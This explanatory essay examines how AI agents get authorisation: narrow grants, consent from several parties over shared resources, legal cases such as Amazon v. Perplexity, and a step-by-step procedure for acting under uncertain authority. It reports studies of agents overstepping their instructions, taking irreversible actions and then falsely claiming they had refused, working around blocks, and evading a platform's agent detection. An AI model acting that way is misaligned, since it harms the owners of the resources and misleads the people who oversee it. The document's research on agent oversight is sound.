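Otsuka and colleagues describe *token vaults*, which keep credentials away from agents and give them only a reference. Someone who steals the reference doesn't get the credential, and the vault's operator can cancel the reference. A vault would still be an attractive target, because an intruder could find many customers' credentials in one place, as happened with Drift.

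### Can anyone write narrow grants for open-ended work?

The ten-minute grant was easy to write because somebody already knew which file to delete. If the procurement manager instead tells the agent to find out why the company is overpaying for steel and fix the problem, the agent might need invoices, contracts or old emails, and nobody can list them in advance. The agent would have to keep stopping to ask for more access under a narrow grant, while a broad one would give up much of the protection that narrowing provides.

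Results from Tran-Truong and colleagues support both worries. When they left out the permission to send data, the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. When they added one unnecessary outside destination to the original grant "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

A capability system doesn't need a complete set of rules in advance, because customers of Hardy's compiler would hand over access to a file when they want the compiler to use it. The manager can likewise give the agent access to three invoices by attaching them to a request. This doesn't work if the agent has to find the invoices itself, and people often give an agent an open-ended task because they want it to find them.

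A company could also start with a broad grant and let the agent write narrower ones as it learns what it needs. But Mellafe Zuvic argues that a model can't safely set its own limits, because text that misleads it into a bad action could also mislead it into a bad limit. He wants the rules to come only from the company's operators, never from a model's output, even output produced before the task began. He is right that such limits don't reliably restrain the model that wrote them. But they can still protect against mistakes by agents further down the chain, and none of them can exceed the original grant.

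His own approach limits the values an agent may use instead of predicting its tasks. The buyer may not know which invoices its agent will need to pay, but it can limit the agent in advance to paying verified accounts, up to a certain sum. His program, ScopeGate, enforces such rules on every action. It blocked all 48 evasions he had prepared and 29 unauthorised attempts by an attacking model that could see why its earlier attempts had failed. It also allowed all ten legitimate actions in the test, but ten is too few to show that an agent could do open-ended work under such rules.

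For the steel problem, the buyer could let the agent read purchasing records for a month, prevent it from sending anything outside the company, and require a separate, short-lived grant for each payment or contract change. The agent could then investigate freely but do little damage. Broad reading would still carry some risk, because in the ServiceNow test, copying one ticket into another was enough to expose confidential data. The buyer would therefore also have to restrict where the agent can write inside the company.

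This answers the objection for the investigation but only partly for the fix. Someone would still have to approve each important change, which could lead to consent fatigue. There is also little evidence about how well narrow grants work over a long task. Tran-Truong and colleagues used five kinds of task, each with only one legitimate destination for the data, and they acknowledge that their tests didn't cover long-term planning.

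## Who decides when several parties have a claim on the same resource?

A ten-minute grant to delete one file limits what an agent can do, but the company that issued it may not be the only party with a say over the file. Suppose a customer asks an AI shopping assistant to go through her order history on a retailer's website. The account belongs to her, but the retailer owns the servers and sets the conditions for using them. The history also includes the home address of a friend she sent a gift to, and he may have privacy rights that neither she nor the retailer can waive.

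That order history has no single owner. The assistant needs to know which of the three parties must agree to each action it takes, and whether one of them can agree on behalf of the others.

### When one may consent and when all must

Two people who share a bank account can often choose whether either of them may withdraw money alone or both must sign. The owners and the money are the same either way, so the bank needs to know which rule they chose, as well as who they are, before it can decide whether to pay out.

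Two companies that share a storage bucket may never have chosen a rule. They have at least four options:

| Rule | What it could suit in the shared bucket |
|---|---|
| Any one party may consent | Reading a price list that both companies already have |
| One party may consent unless another objects | Moving old lists to an archive after a week's notice |
| All parties must consent | Deleting the only record of an agreed price |
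| Each party consents to its own part | Letting an outside analyst use the buyer's account to see the supplier's prices |

In the analyst's case, the buyer decides who may use its account, and the supplier decides who may see its prices. If an agent asked the buyer for both permissions, only the one for the account would be valid.

Requiring everyone's consent prevents more mistakes but causes more delay. Suppose three parties decide independently, and each would wrongly approve a harmful deletion 5% of the time. If the agent asks all three and needs only one approval, the deletion has a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance of being approved. If all three must approve, the chance falls to 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But if each party independently has an 80% chance of replying within a day, the agent has only a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of getting all three answers by then.

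These figures are invented, and they assume the parties reply and make mistakes independently. If all three trust the same wrong label on a file, the second and third approvals add almost no protection.

Joint consent therefore makes most sense for actions that nobody can undo. It also gives every party a veto, so a supplier in a price dispute could stop the buyer from tidying its own storage.

### The courthouse in Dallas County

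In 2019, two security testers went to jail because a state and a county disagreed about who could permit their test. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, had hired the security firm Coalfire to test its defences. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers' own account, describes the job as a simulated attack on both computer systems and buildings, with permission for physical tests at five locations. The written rules allowed lockpicking as long as it caused no significant damage, according to Briefly's *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, a summary of an Ars Technica report.

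That September, the two men set off an alarm inside the Dallas County Courthouse shortly after midnight. Deputies arrived and looked at their authorisation papers. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that six law enforcement officials told them they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them charged with felony burglary. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), he insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that nobody else could authorise such work. The men spent about 20 hours in jail before their release on $100,000 bail.

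The Judicial Branch then weakened the testers' position. It confirmed that it had hired Coalfire to look for vulnerabilities in its electronic records but said it had not intended or anticipated a forced entry into a building, according to SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers*.

The case therefore involved two disputes. The first was whether the state had agreed to a break-in at all. If the written rules did allow lockpicking, the testers had the better argument, whatever Judicial Branch officials had imagined. The second was whether the state had the authority to agree to a break-in at a county courthouse. The testers' papers couldn't settle that, because the state had issued them.

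Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespassing in October 2019 and dropped them before a trial expected the following April, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*, which cites court documents. Dark Reading's *Coalfire CEO Wants Criminal Charges Against His Employees Dropped* reported that Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, had said the reduction wasn't enough. Leonard still insisted that the men had acted illegally.

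The two men sued the county and Leonard for wrongful arrest and defamation. On 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrest, they agreed to drop the lawsuit in return for $600,000. Neither the settlement nor the dismissal of the charges decided who could authorise a break-in at the courthouse. The men say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, and $600,000 is a large sum for a county to pay if it expected to win, but the lawsuit ended without a verdict.

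The state could have asked the county to sign the authorisation too. It would have needed to ask the right person, because the sheriff wasn't satisfied with the papers even though the deputies seemed to be.

### A platform that overrules its users

Online platforms have had similar disputes with companies that act for their users. In the United States, many of these cases involve the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that makes it illegal to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. A company can sue under the CFAA if a violation costs it at least $5,000 in a year.

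In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. It offered its users rewards for inviting friends, and caused messages to go to those friends within Facebook. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, but Power carried on.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, ruled for Facebook on its Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) claim. According to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, the court held that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users voluntarily shared their logins, and that access that continues after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised.

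The court compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and takes a shotgun to the bank. The bank can ban that person from the building, even though the friend agreed to the visit. The visitor needs permission from both the friend, who controls the box, and the bank, which controls the premises.

But the court held Power liable only for what it did after Facebook's letter. Until then, Power could reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough. In practice, this resembles the rule that one party may consent unless another objects.

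### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, which runs on the user's own computer. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) claimed that Perplexity had earlier agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies settled on terms, but then changed course. The dispute centred on the *user-agent string*, a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to use this string to reveal that an agent was active. Doing so would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

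Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. It alleges that after it blocked Comet, Perplexity released an update to evade the block, according to *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the Assistant's user-agent string.

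On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. A central question was whether the customer's consent was enough for Perplexity's Comet to enter their Amazon account, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Chesney found that it wasn't, and saw strong evidence that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. Perplexity argued that the order would make it lose its early lead in AI shopping tools, but she replied that people could still use Comet on other websites, as Courthouse News reported. The order had little practical effect because the appeals court suspended it while Perplexity appealed.

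On appeal, Perplexity argued that "access" means entering a computer system, and that none of its computers had entered Amazon's. Amazon's pages went to the customer's computer first, and only screenshots reached Perplexity. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details without Apple itself accessing the store. Amazon replied that Safari passively displays pages, while the Assistant moves around the store by itself under the direction of Perplexity's servers. It argued that Perplexity was therefore responsible for what the Assistant did, just as Power had been responsible for messages its users had asked for.

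On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). The three judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity probably had not accessed them. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool.

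That reasoning let the judges avoid the hardest question, which is whether the customer's consent or Amazon's refusal should prevail. Under the CFAA, that matters only if Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers. The ruling also leaves *Power Ventures* in place. Smith points out that the court in that case assumed without discussion that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

The ruling is narrow in other ways. According to the law firm Shumaker, the judges left open whether different facts could show that Perplexity controlled the Assistant enough to have entered Amazon's servers itself. They also didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's conduct under other areas of law, such as tort (civil wrongs). And because they were reviewing a temporary order, they judged only how likely Amazon was to win.

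Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

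Perplexity asked Chesney to dismiss the amended case. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had removed parts of the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The court has not issued a final judgment.

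The August decision relied on a description of Comet in which only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Its reasoning would be much harder to apply to Comet on any device where Perplexity's servers turn out to contact Amazon directly.

### What the rulings mean for an agent's operator

In the states the Ninth Circuit covers, an agent's technical design now affects who is legally responsible for its visits. A company whose own servers log in to a platform after the platform has told it to stop is in much the same position as Power. A company whose software runs in the customer's browser has a better defence against a hacking claim, at least for now. Other federal appeals courts don't have to follow either ruling, and neither settles the law in other countries.

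An agent with a defence against a hacking claim may still lack permission to use a store. In September, Amazon also began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". If the customer is the one who accesses the store, as the Ninth Circuit found, the customer's promises to Amazon matter more. A customer who has agreed not to use such an agent can't give it permission to use the store, though a court would still have to decide whether the agreement is enforceable and what it covers.

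Amazon argues more broadly that services should be able to decide whether to deal with an agent. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

Perplexity responds that people should be free to choose their own AI. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports its claim that Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Amazon also sells its own AI agents, so its refusals can protect its business as well as its customers. The Ninth Circuit gave Perplexity's side some weight, warning that an injunction would "impair consumer choice".

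Both arguments have some force. A retailer has good reason to want to know when software is operating a customer's account, but that only justifies requiring agents to identify themselves, not banning every agent that does. An agent that hides from a platform gives the platform no chance to refuse, so the agent can't treat the lack of a refusal as consent.

### Deciding who decides

Amazon and Meta already do business, but they hadn't agreed on whether Meta's agent could shop in Amazon's store. Bishop (2026) asks in *Amazon’s fight with Meta* whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents, and how payment would work if they did. Two companies with a supply contract can settle much of this between themselves.

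The agreement has to cover each action, because the same company may have the final word on one and no say on another. For the shared bucket, it might look like this:

| Action | Whose consent it needs | Who gives it | If someone objects or nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a price list | Either company's | The agreement itself | Either company may suspend access |
| Archive an old list | Either company's, after seven days' notice | Procurement manager or head of pricing | An objection stops the move, but silence doesn't |
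| Delete a list | Both companies' | Procurement manager and head of pricing | The file stays |
| Show a list to an outsider | The company that wrote it | That company's named manager | The list stays private |
| Change this table | Both companies' | A director at each | The old version applies |

The companies would need to list an account identifier and a deputy for each role, so that deletions can still go ahead when the person in that role is on holiday. The last row prevents a manager from gaining new powers by editing the rules.

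The companies also need a way to settle disputes. The two managers could have two working days to agree. If they can't, the question would go to a director at each company, and then to a mediator named in the supply contract. Until the dispute is settled, the agent follows the last column of the table. This interim rule matters more for agents than for people. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can spread a failure through a system faster than a person can intervene, and a week-long dispute process won't help if the agent has already deleted the file.

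Doing nothing by default could cause harm if, for example, a price list has leaked or a law requires its deletion by Friday. The companies could let either of them lock a file immediately without the other's consent, since they can unlock it later.

Reid and colleagues also recommend an old rule from human organisations, that nobody can both start and approve a consequential action. In the shared bucket, the agent that proposes a deletion shouldn't hold the credentials to approve it. Ideally, the storage service would block the deletion of a file until both companies had approved it. If it can't do that, the companies would need to remove the agent's direct permission to delete and route deletions through a program that requires both approvals.

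### Who can put the rules into effect

Under singular governance, one organisation can write the table and enforce it alone. Reid and colleagues divide the work of federated governance between each organisation and the framework the organisations share. The buyer can restrict its own agent immediately, but to give the supplier's agent new limits or make the supplier keep records, it needs the supplier's agreement or a rule from a platform that both companies have joined. Shared identity registries and logs also belong to the framework.

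An agreement binds only the parties that signed it. If the supplier's subcontractor adds files to the bucket, the subcontractor may have rights that the buyer and supplier can't waive. The two companies can require each other to get permission from subcontractors first, and they can publish an address for complaints from people whose details appear in the files.

In open environments, an agent's operator may have nobody to sign an agreement with. According to Reid and colleagues, a company can then tightly restrict what its agent does, for instance by limiting it to services that have published terms for agents, or join others in voluntary standards and shared infrastructure. A retailer could publish a rule for visiting agents and ask them to sign their requests, but an operator that wants to avoid the rule can have its agent send unsigned requests.

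Reid and colleagues conclude that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close some of these gaps. They outline the gaps for policymakers but don't recommend particular laws.

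## What should an agent do before acting when ownership or authority is unclear?

Two companies can agree in advance who must approve a deletion, but an agent will often start work before they do. It then has an instruction and a working credential, but does not fully know who else has a say.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents behave when nothing technical stops them from overstepping. It built 286 tasks from 44 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's code on the forum. Agents could complete every task without overstepping, but they did something unauthorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

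The tasks came from known failures, so the rate in ordinary work may be lower. Agents overstepped about as often with a lot of reasoning (19.1% of runs) as with little (19.3%). In matched tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary working pressures (23.5%) than when an attacker had planted instructions (17.6%). An agent therefore needs a routine for everyday uncertainty as well as a defence against attackers.

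### Seven steps

The procedure below combines lessons from the rules, failures and studies in this field. No standard contains it in this form, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

1. **Name the exact resource and action.** Turn "clean up the old files" into a list of files and a command, and find out whether anyone could reverse it.
2. **List whose consent the action needs.** Include anyone with a right under a contract or a law, even if they have no access to the system.
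3. **Gather evidence of ownership.** Prefer records that the person making the request could not have written.
4. **Check the instruction's source and scope.** Establish who sent it, whether that person may decide this, and whether the instruction covers this action.
5. **Look for contradictions.** Search for facts that would make the plan wrong.
6. **Act, ask or stop.**
7. **Record why.**

The first step matters because agents tend to fill the gaps in an instruction themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic has since built a separate model that reviews actions before they run, to block this kind of guess. The reviewer treats anything the agent chose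 itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, which is a sensible default for the fourth step too.

An agent has to look for contradictions before it does anything irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single detail that means the agent should refuse or ask, such as a file labelled as the 2024 version of a policy when the official register lists 2025.

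The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents took an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight, before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Some claimed afterwards that they had refused. The tested models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### The shared bucket, up to the decision

The procurement manager has told the buyer's agent to delete the outdated price files. With some further invented details, the first five steps might turn up the following:

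| Step | What the agent finds |
|---|---|
| Resource and action | Twelve monthly lists in `shared-prices/2025/`. The bucket keeps no earlier versions, so a deletion would be permanent. |
| Consent | The action needs the buyer's consent and the supplier's, because the supplier wrote eight of the lists and may own the bucket. |
| Ownership | The bucket's account is not on the buyer's list, which leaves about a 5% chance that the buyer owns it. |
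| Instruction | It came from the manager's own account, and the buyer's rules let the manager delete old price lists. But the manager wrote "outdated" without naming any files. |
| Contradictions | An email from the supplier disputes the price in `march.csv`. |

The buyer has agreed to delete something, though not necessarily all twelve lists. The supplier has agreed to nothing so far.

### Putting numbers on the choice

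Suppose an authorised deletion brings a benefit of 10, an unauthorised one causes harm of 1,000, and asking costs 2 in time and delay. Suppose also that the answer is always correct. If *p* is the probability that the deletion is authorised, the expected values are:

- **Act:** 10*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*)
- **Ask:** 10*p* − 2, because the agent deletes the files only after a yes
- **Stop:** 0

Asking is better than acting when 1,000(1 − *p*) is more than 2, which means *p* is below 99.8%. Asking is better than stopping when 10*p* is more than 2, which means *p* is above 20%. The agent should therefore ask when *p* is between 20% and 99.8%.

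The bucket's name alone had suggested a 70% chance that the buyer owned it, before the account identifier lowered the figure to 5%. If the buyer's ownership were enough to authorise the deletion, the three choices would have these values:

| Chance that the deletion is authorised | Act | Ask | Stop | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −293 | 5 | 0 | Ask |
| 5% | −949.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Stop |

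At 5%, the agent should stop trying to justify the deletion on the grounds that the buyer owns the bucket. It can still ask for the supplier's consent. If it thinks the supplier is 60% likely to agree, asking is worth 10 × 0.6 − 2 = 4, which is better than stopping.

The size of the harm also matters. If the agent could archive the lists instead, and doing so wrongly caused harm of only 5, acting at 70% would be worth 5.5, slightly more than asking. Finding a reversible way to do the job can therefore be more useful than improving the estimate.

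The result depends heavily on the answer being correct. At 70%, asking becomes worse than stopping if the person answering approves more than about 1.7% of unauthorised deletions. An agent should therefore take as much care in choosing whom to ask as in deciding whether to ask.

### Confidence and consent

Above 99.8% confidence, acting without asking has the highest expected value. The main objection is that however confident the buyer's agent is, it still needs the supplier's consent to the deletion. The supplier would also bear most of the harm while the buyer got the benefit, so comparing expected values lets the buyer risk the supplier's records for its own gain.

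Zhang and colleagues argue that overstepping damages the relationship between a user and an agent even if nothing goes wrong. In their example, a user asks which of her emails she could delete, and the agent deletes a few advertisements itself. She loses nothing of value, but she had asked for suggestions and kept the decision for herself.

The objection holds when the agent is only predicting consent. An agent that is 99.9% sure the supplier *would* agree should still ask. The objection is weaker when the agent has evidence that the supplier *has* agreed, because every check of a signature, contract or account leaves some doubt, and an agent that required certainty could never act. The probability in the calculation should therefore be the chance that valid consent already exists and covers this action.

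With that restriction, an agent can still use the calculation to decide whether a question is worth asking and whether a reversible action would be better, but it can't treat the result as consent.

### Whom to ask and how

The agent should get the contact details for confirming a request from a source other than the request itself. If an email asks for a deletion and gives a phone number for confirmation, an impostor who wrote the email could also answer the phone. The agents that checked a supposedly stolen Discord account by asking that account made this mistake. In the shared-bucket case, if the supply contract lets the supplier's head of pricing decide what happens to shared records and lists that person's address, the agent should write to that address.

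When an agent asks a person for approval, it should name the action. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends describing the actual external effect, such as sending a particular email and attachment to particular people, instead of asking "continue?" Showing the person a command may not be enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

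The agent also needs to separate questions of fact from requests for permission. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which giving a reason for a cancellation does not authorise it. The system then shows the customer the exact action and asks for confirmation. That confirmation allows the action once, and the system must ask again if the action or its consequences change.

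*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found that a plain "yes" doesn't settle every kind of question. After receiving a fixed approval, models went ahead 97.5% of the time if they had asked a simple permission question, but only 33.3% of the time if they had asked about timing, because "yes" didn't tell them when to act.

If nobody replies, the files should stay where they are. In the English contract case *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard no more. The court held that the nephew had not accepted the offer by staying silent. Silence can count as consent if the parties agreed beforehand that it would, for example after seven days' notice of a plan to archive a price list.

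The buyer's agent should start with the procurement manager, who is the cheapest person to ask. Suppose the manager confirms that "outdated" meant all twelve lists. The agent can then write to the supplier's head of pricing:

> We would like to permanently delete the twelve price lists for 2025 in shared-prices. One of them, march.csv, covers a price you have disputed.
>
> 1. Which of the twelve files may we delete?
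> 2. Is the bucket in your account, and if so, what is the account number?
>
> We will keep every file unless you tell us we may delete it.

A bare "yes" would not answer either question, so the agent would have to write again. Suppose the head of pricing instead gives the account number, agrees to eleven deletions and refuses the twelfth. The agent deletes the eleven files, using the supplier's account number as the expected owner, and keeps `march.csv`. It then records the decision:

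```
action:    permanently delete 11 of the 12 files in shared-prices/2025/
kept:      march.csv (supplier refused; price in dispute)
request:   procurement manager, who confirmed the file names
approval:  supplier's head of pricing
contact:   address in the supply contract
owner:     supplier's account, number from the head of pricing
scope:     these 11 files, unchanged, one deletion
```

The buyer should keep this record where the agent can't alter it. If the supplier later complains that a file is missing, both companies can see who approved its deletion and how the agent found that person.

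### Rules of engagement

Security testers try to answer most of these questions before they start. They and the client agree written *rules of engagement* that set out the targets, the permitted methods, the dates and whom to contact if something goes wrong. The template in NIST's 2008 guide to security testing also has space for signatures and for systems the testers must leave alone.

A company could give its agent something similar. For the shared bucket, the company would list the accounts and folders the agent may change, the actions it may take on each, an end date, and a contact at the supplier. Anything not on the list would be off limits until someone with the authority added it. The company should also specify when the agent may give up. Anthropic's research model had neither a clear scope nor the option to give up when it broke into a stranger's system.

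Written rules work best when somebody knows the targets in advance. They also bind only the parties that agreed to them, as the testers at the Dallas County Courthouse discovered. A buyer can restrict its own agent with a list it writes alone, but that list can't give the agent the supplier's permission.

### Do agents ask when they should?

Several studies from 2026 suggest that agents ask too rarely. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents asked the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Across all agents, 14.0% of the runs in which the agent asked involved overstepping, compared with 21.6% of the runs in which it didn't.

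The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the software around it, the amount of reasoning and the subject of the task. It is still only an association, because agents may have asked more often in tasks where the right answer was easier to see. The simulated user was also always available and refused every request to go beyond the task, whereas real people may sometimes be unavailable or agree to such requests.

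Pochampally compared what ten models said they would do with what they did. When he showed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a proposed action, it chose to ask the user in 47.5% of cases. When it had to carry out the same tasks with tools, it asked in 4.2%. Every model asked less often when acting. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but the results show that a company can't rely on a model's answers about hypothetical actions to predict how carefully it will work.

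*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports a similar gap in question answering. The models could often identify an ambiguous question when asked to classify it, but rarely asked for clarification on their own. Retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. If agents behave the same way, one that has read a folder of contracts might be less likely to check with anyone.

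People also disagree about when an agent should ask. Three computer-science students labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. The models almost always held back when the user hadn't requested the proposed action, but in eight of twelve such cases most of the students wanted the agent to act. A company can reduce this disagreement by writing down its rules. In Pochampally's tests with explicit rules, three models decided correctly whether to act or ask at least 97% of the time.

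### Where should the check sit?

After Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real organisations' systems, Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck told SC Media that authorisation "has to live in the infrastructure". He wants networks to block an agent's outgoing connections by default. Manoj Nair of Snyk called for "an independent check between the agent and the action". Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in this answer. The alternative is to rely more on stating the scope clearly in the prompt and on training that improves the model's judgement.

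In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 76 harmless tasks, with and without a passage stating what the user had consented to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model GLM-4.6, overstepped in 17.1% of tasks without the passage and in none with it. In a larger set of tasks where the researchers also varied other features, the difference fell to 2.6 percentage points. Stating what the user has consented to seems to help, but perhaps much less than the first result suggests.

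The software around the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code. The researchers had turned off Claude Code's approval step, and the two programs also differ in other ways.

#### When the check is a person

Asking a person to approve every action works poorly if the person stops reading. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. The company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

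If people wrongly approved unauthorised deletions that often, asking at 70% in the earlier calculation would be worth about −254, nearly as bad as acting without asking. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic was testing a product it sells. But the decline over a session suggests that each unnecessary question may make the next answer less reliable. Anthropic's users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual requests, so a single well-prepared question may get more attention than a dozen small ones.

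Frequent approval prompts can lead people to stop reviewing what an agent does. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems. In 80 of them, people had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts.

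Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Some approved each action individually, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's unrequested activity. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment, so the exact difference is uncertain.

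#### When the check is a program

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely control. In an early test, Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted something that looked like consent. For example, when a user asked an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

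The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its searches. This prevents a misled agent from persuading the reviewer to approve its commands. In the shared-bucket case, however, the reviewer would also not see whose account held the bucket or that the supplier disputed a price. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes a related point about human approval, that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. The command to delete `march.csv` differs from the command to delete `april.csv` only in the filename.

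Fixed technical limits, such as a *sandbox* (an isolated area that limits what an agent can reach), don't depend on anyone's attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that sandboxing reduced the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but adds that a sandbox works only if somebody configures it correctly. Anthropic and Irregular wrongly believed that their security exercises had no internet access.

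Limits also need updating. Anthropic notes that each new capability requires changes to a sandbox, and that its own list of dangerous permissions will inevitably be incomplete. A list of approved accounts or managers can become outdated as soon as someone changes jobs. An agent using an outdated list may be blocked from legitimate work or keep accepting instructions from a person who no longer has authority.

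*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that an agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing. This is useful only if the person objected to the method rather than the goal. Anthropic's system tells Claude not to work around a block, and hands the decision to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

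For the price lists, the storage service could block any deletion the supplier had not approved, however confident the agent was. The agent would still have to notice the dispute over March and mention it when asking for approval, so a company needs both outside enforcement and good judgement from the agent. It should prioritise outside enforcement for irreversible actions, because a mistake by the agent would then lead to a blocked request instead of a lost file.
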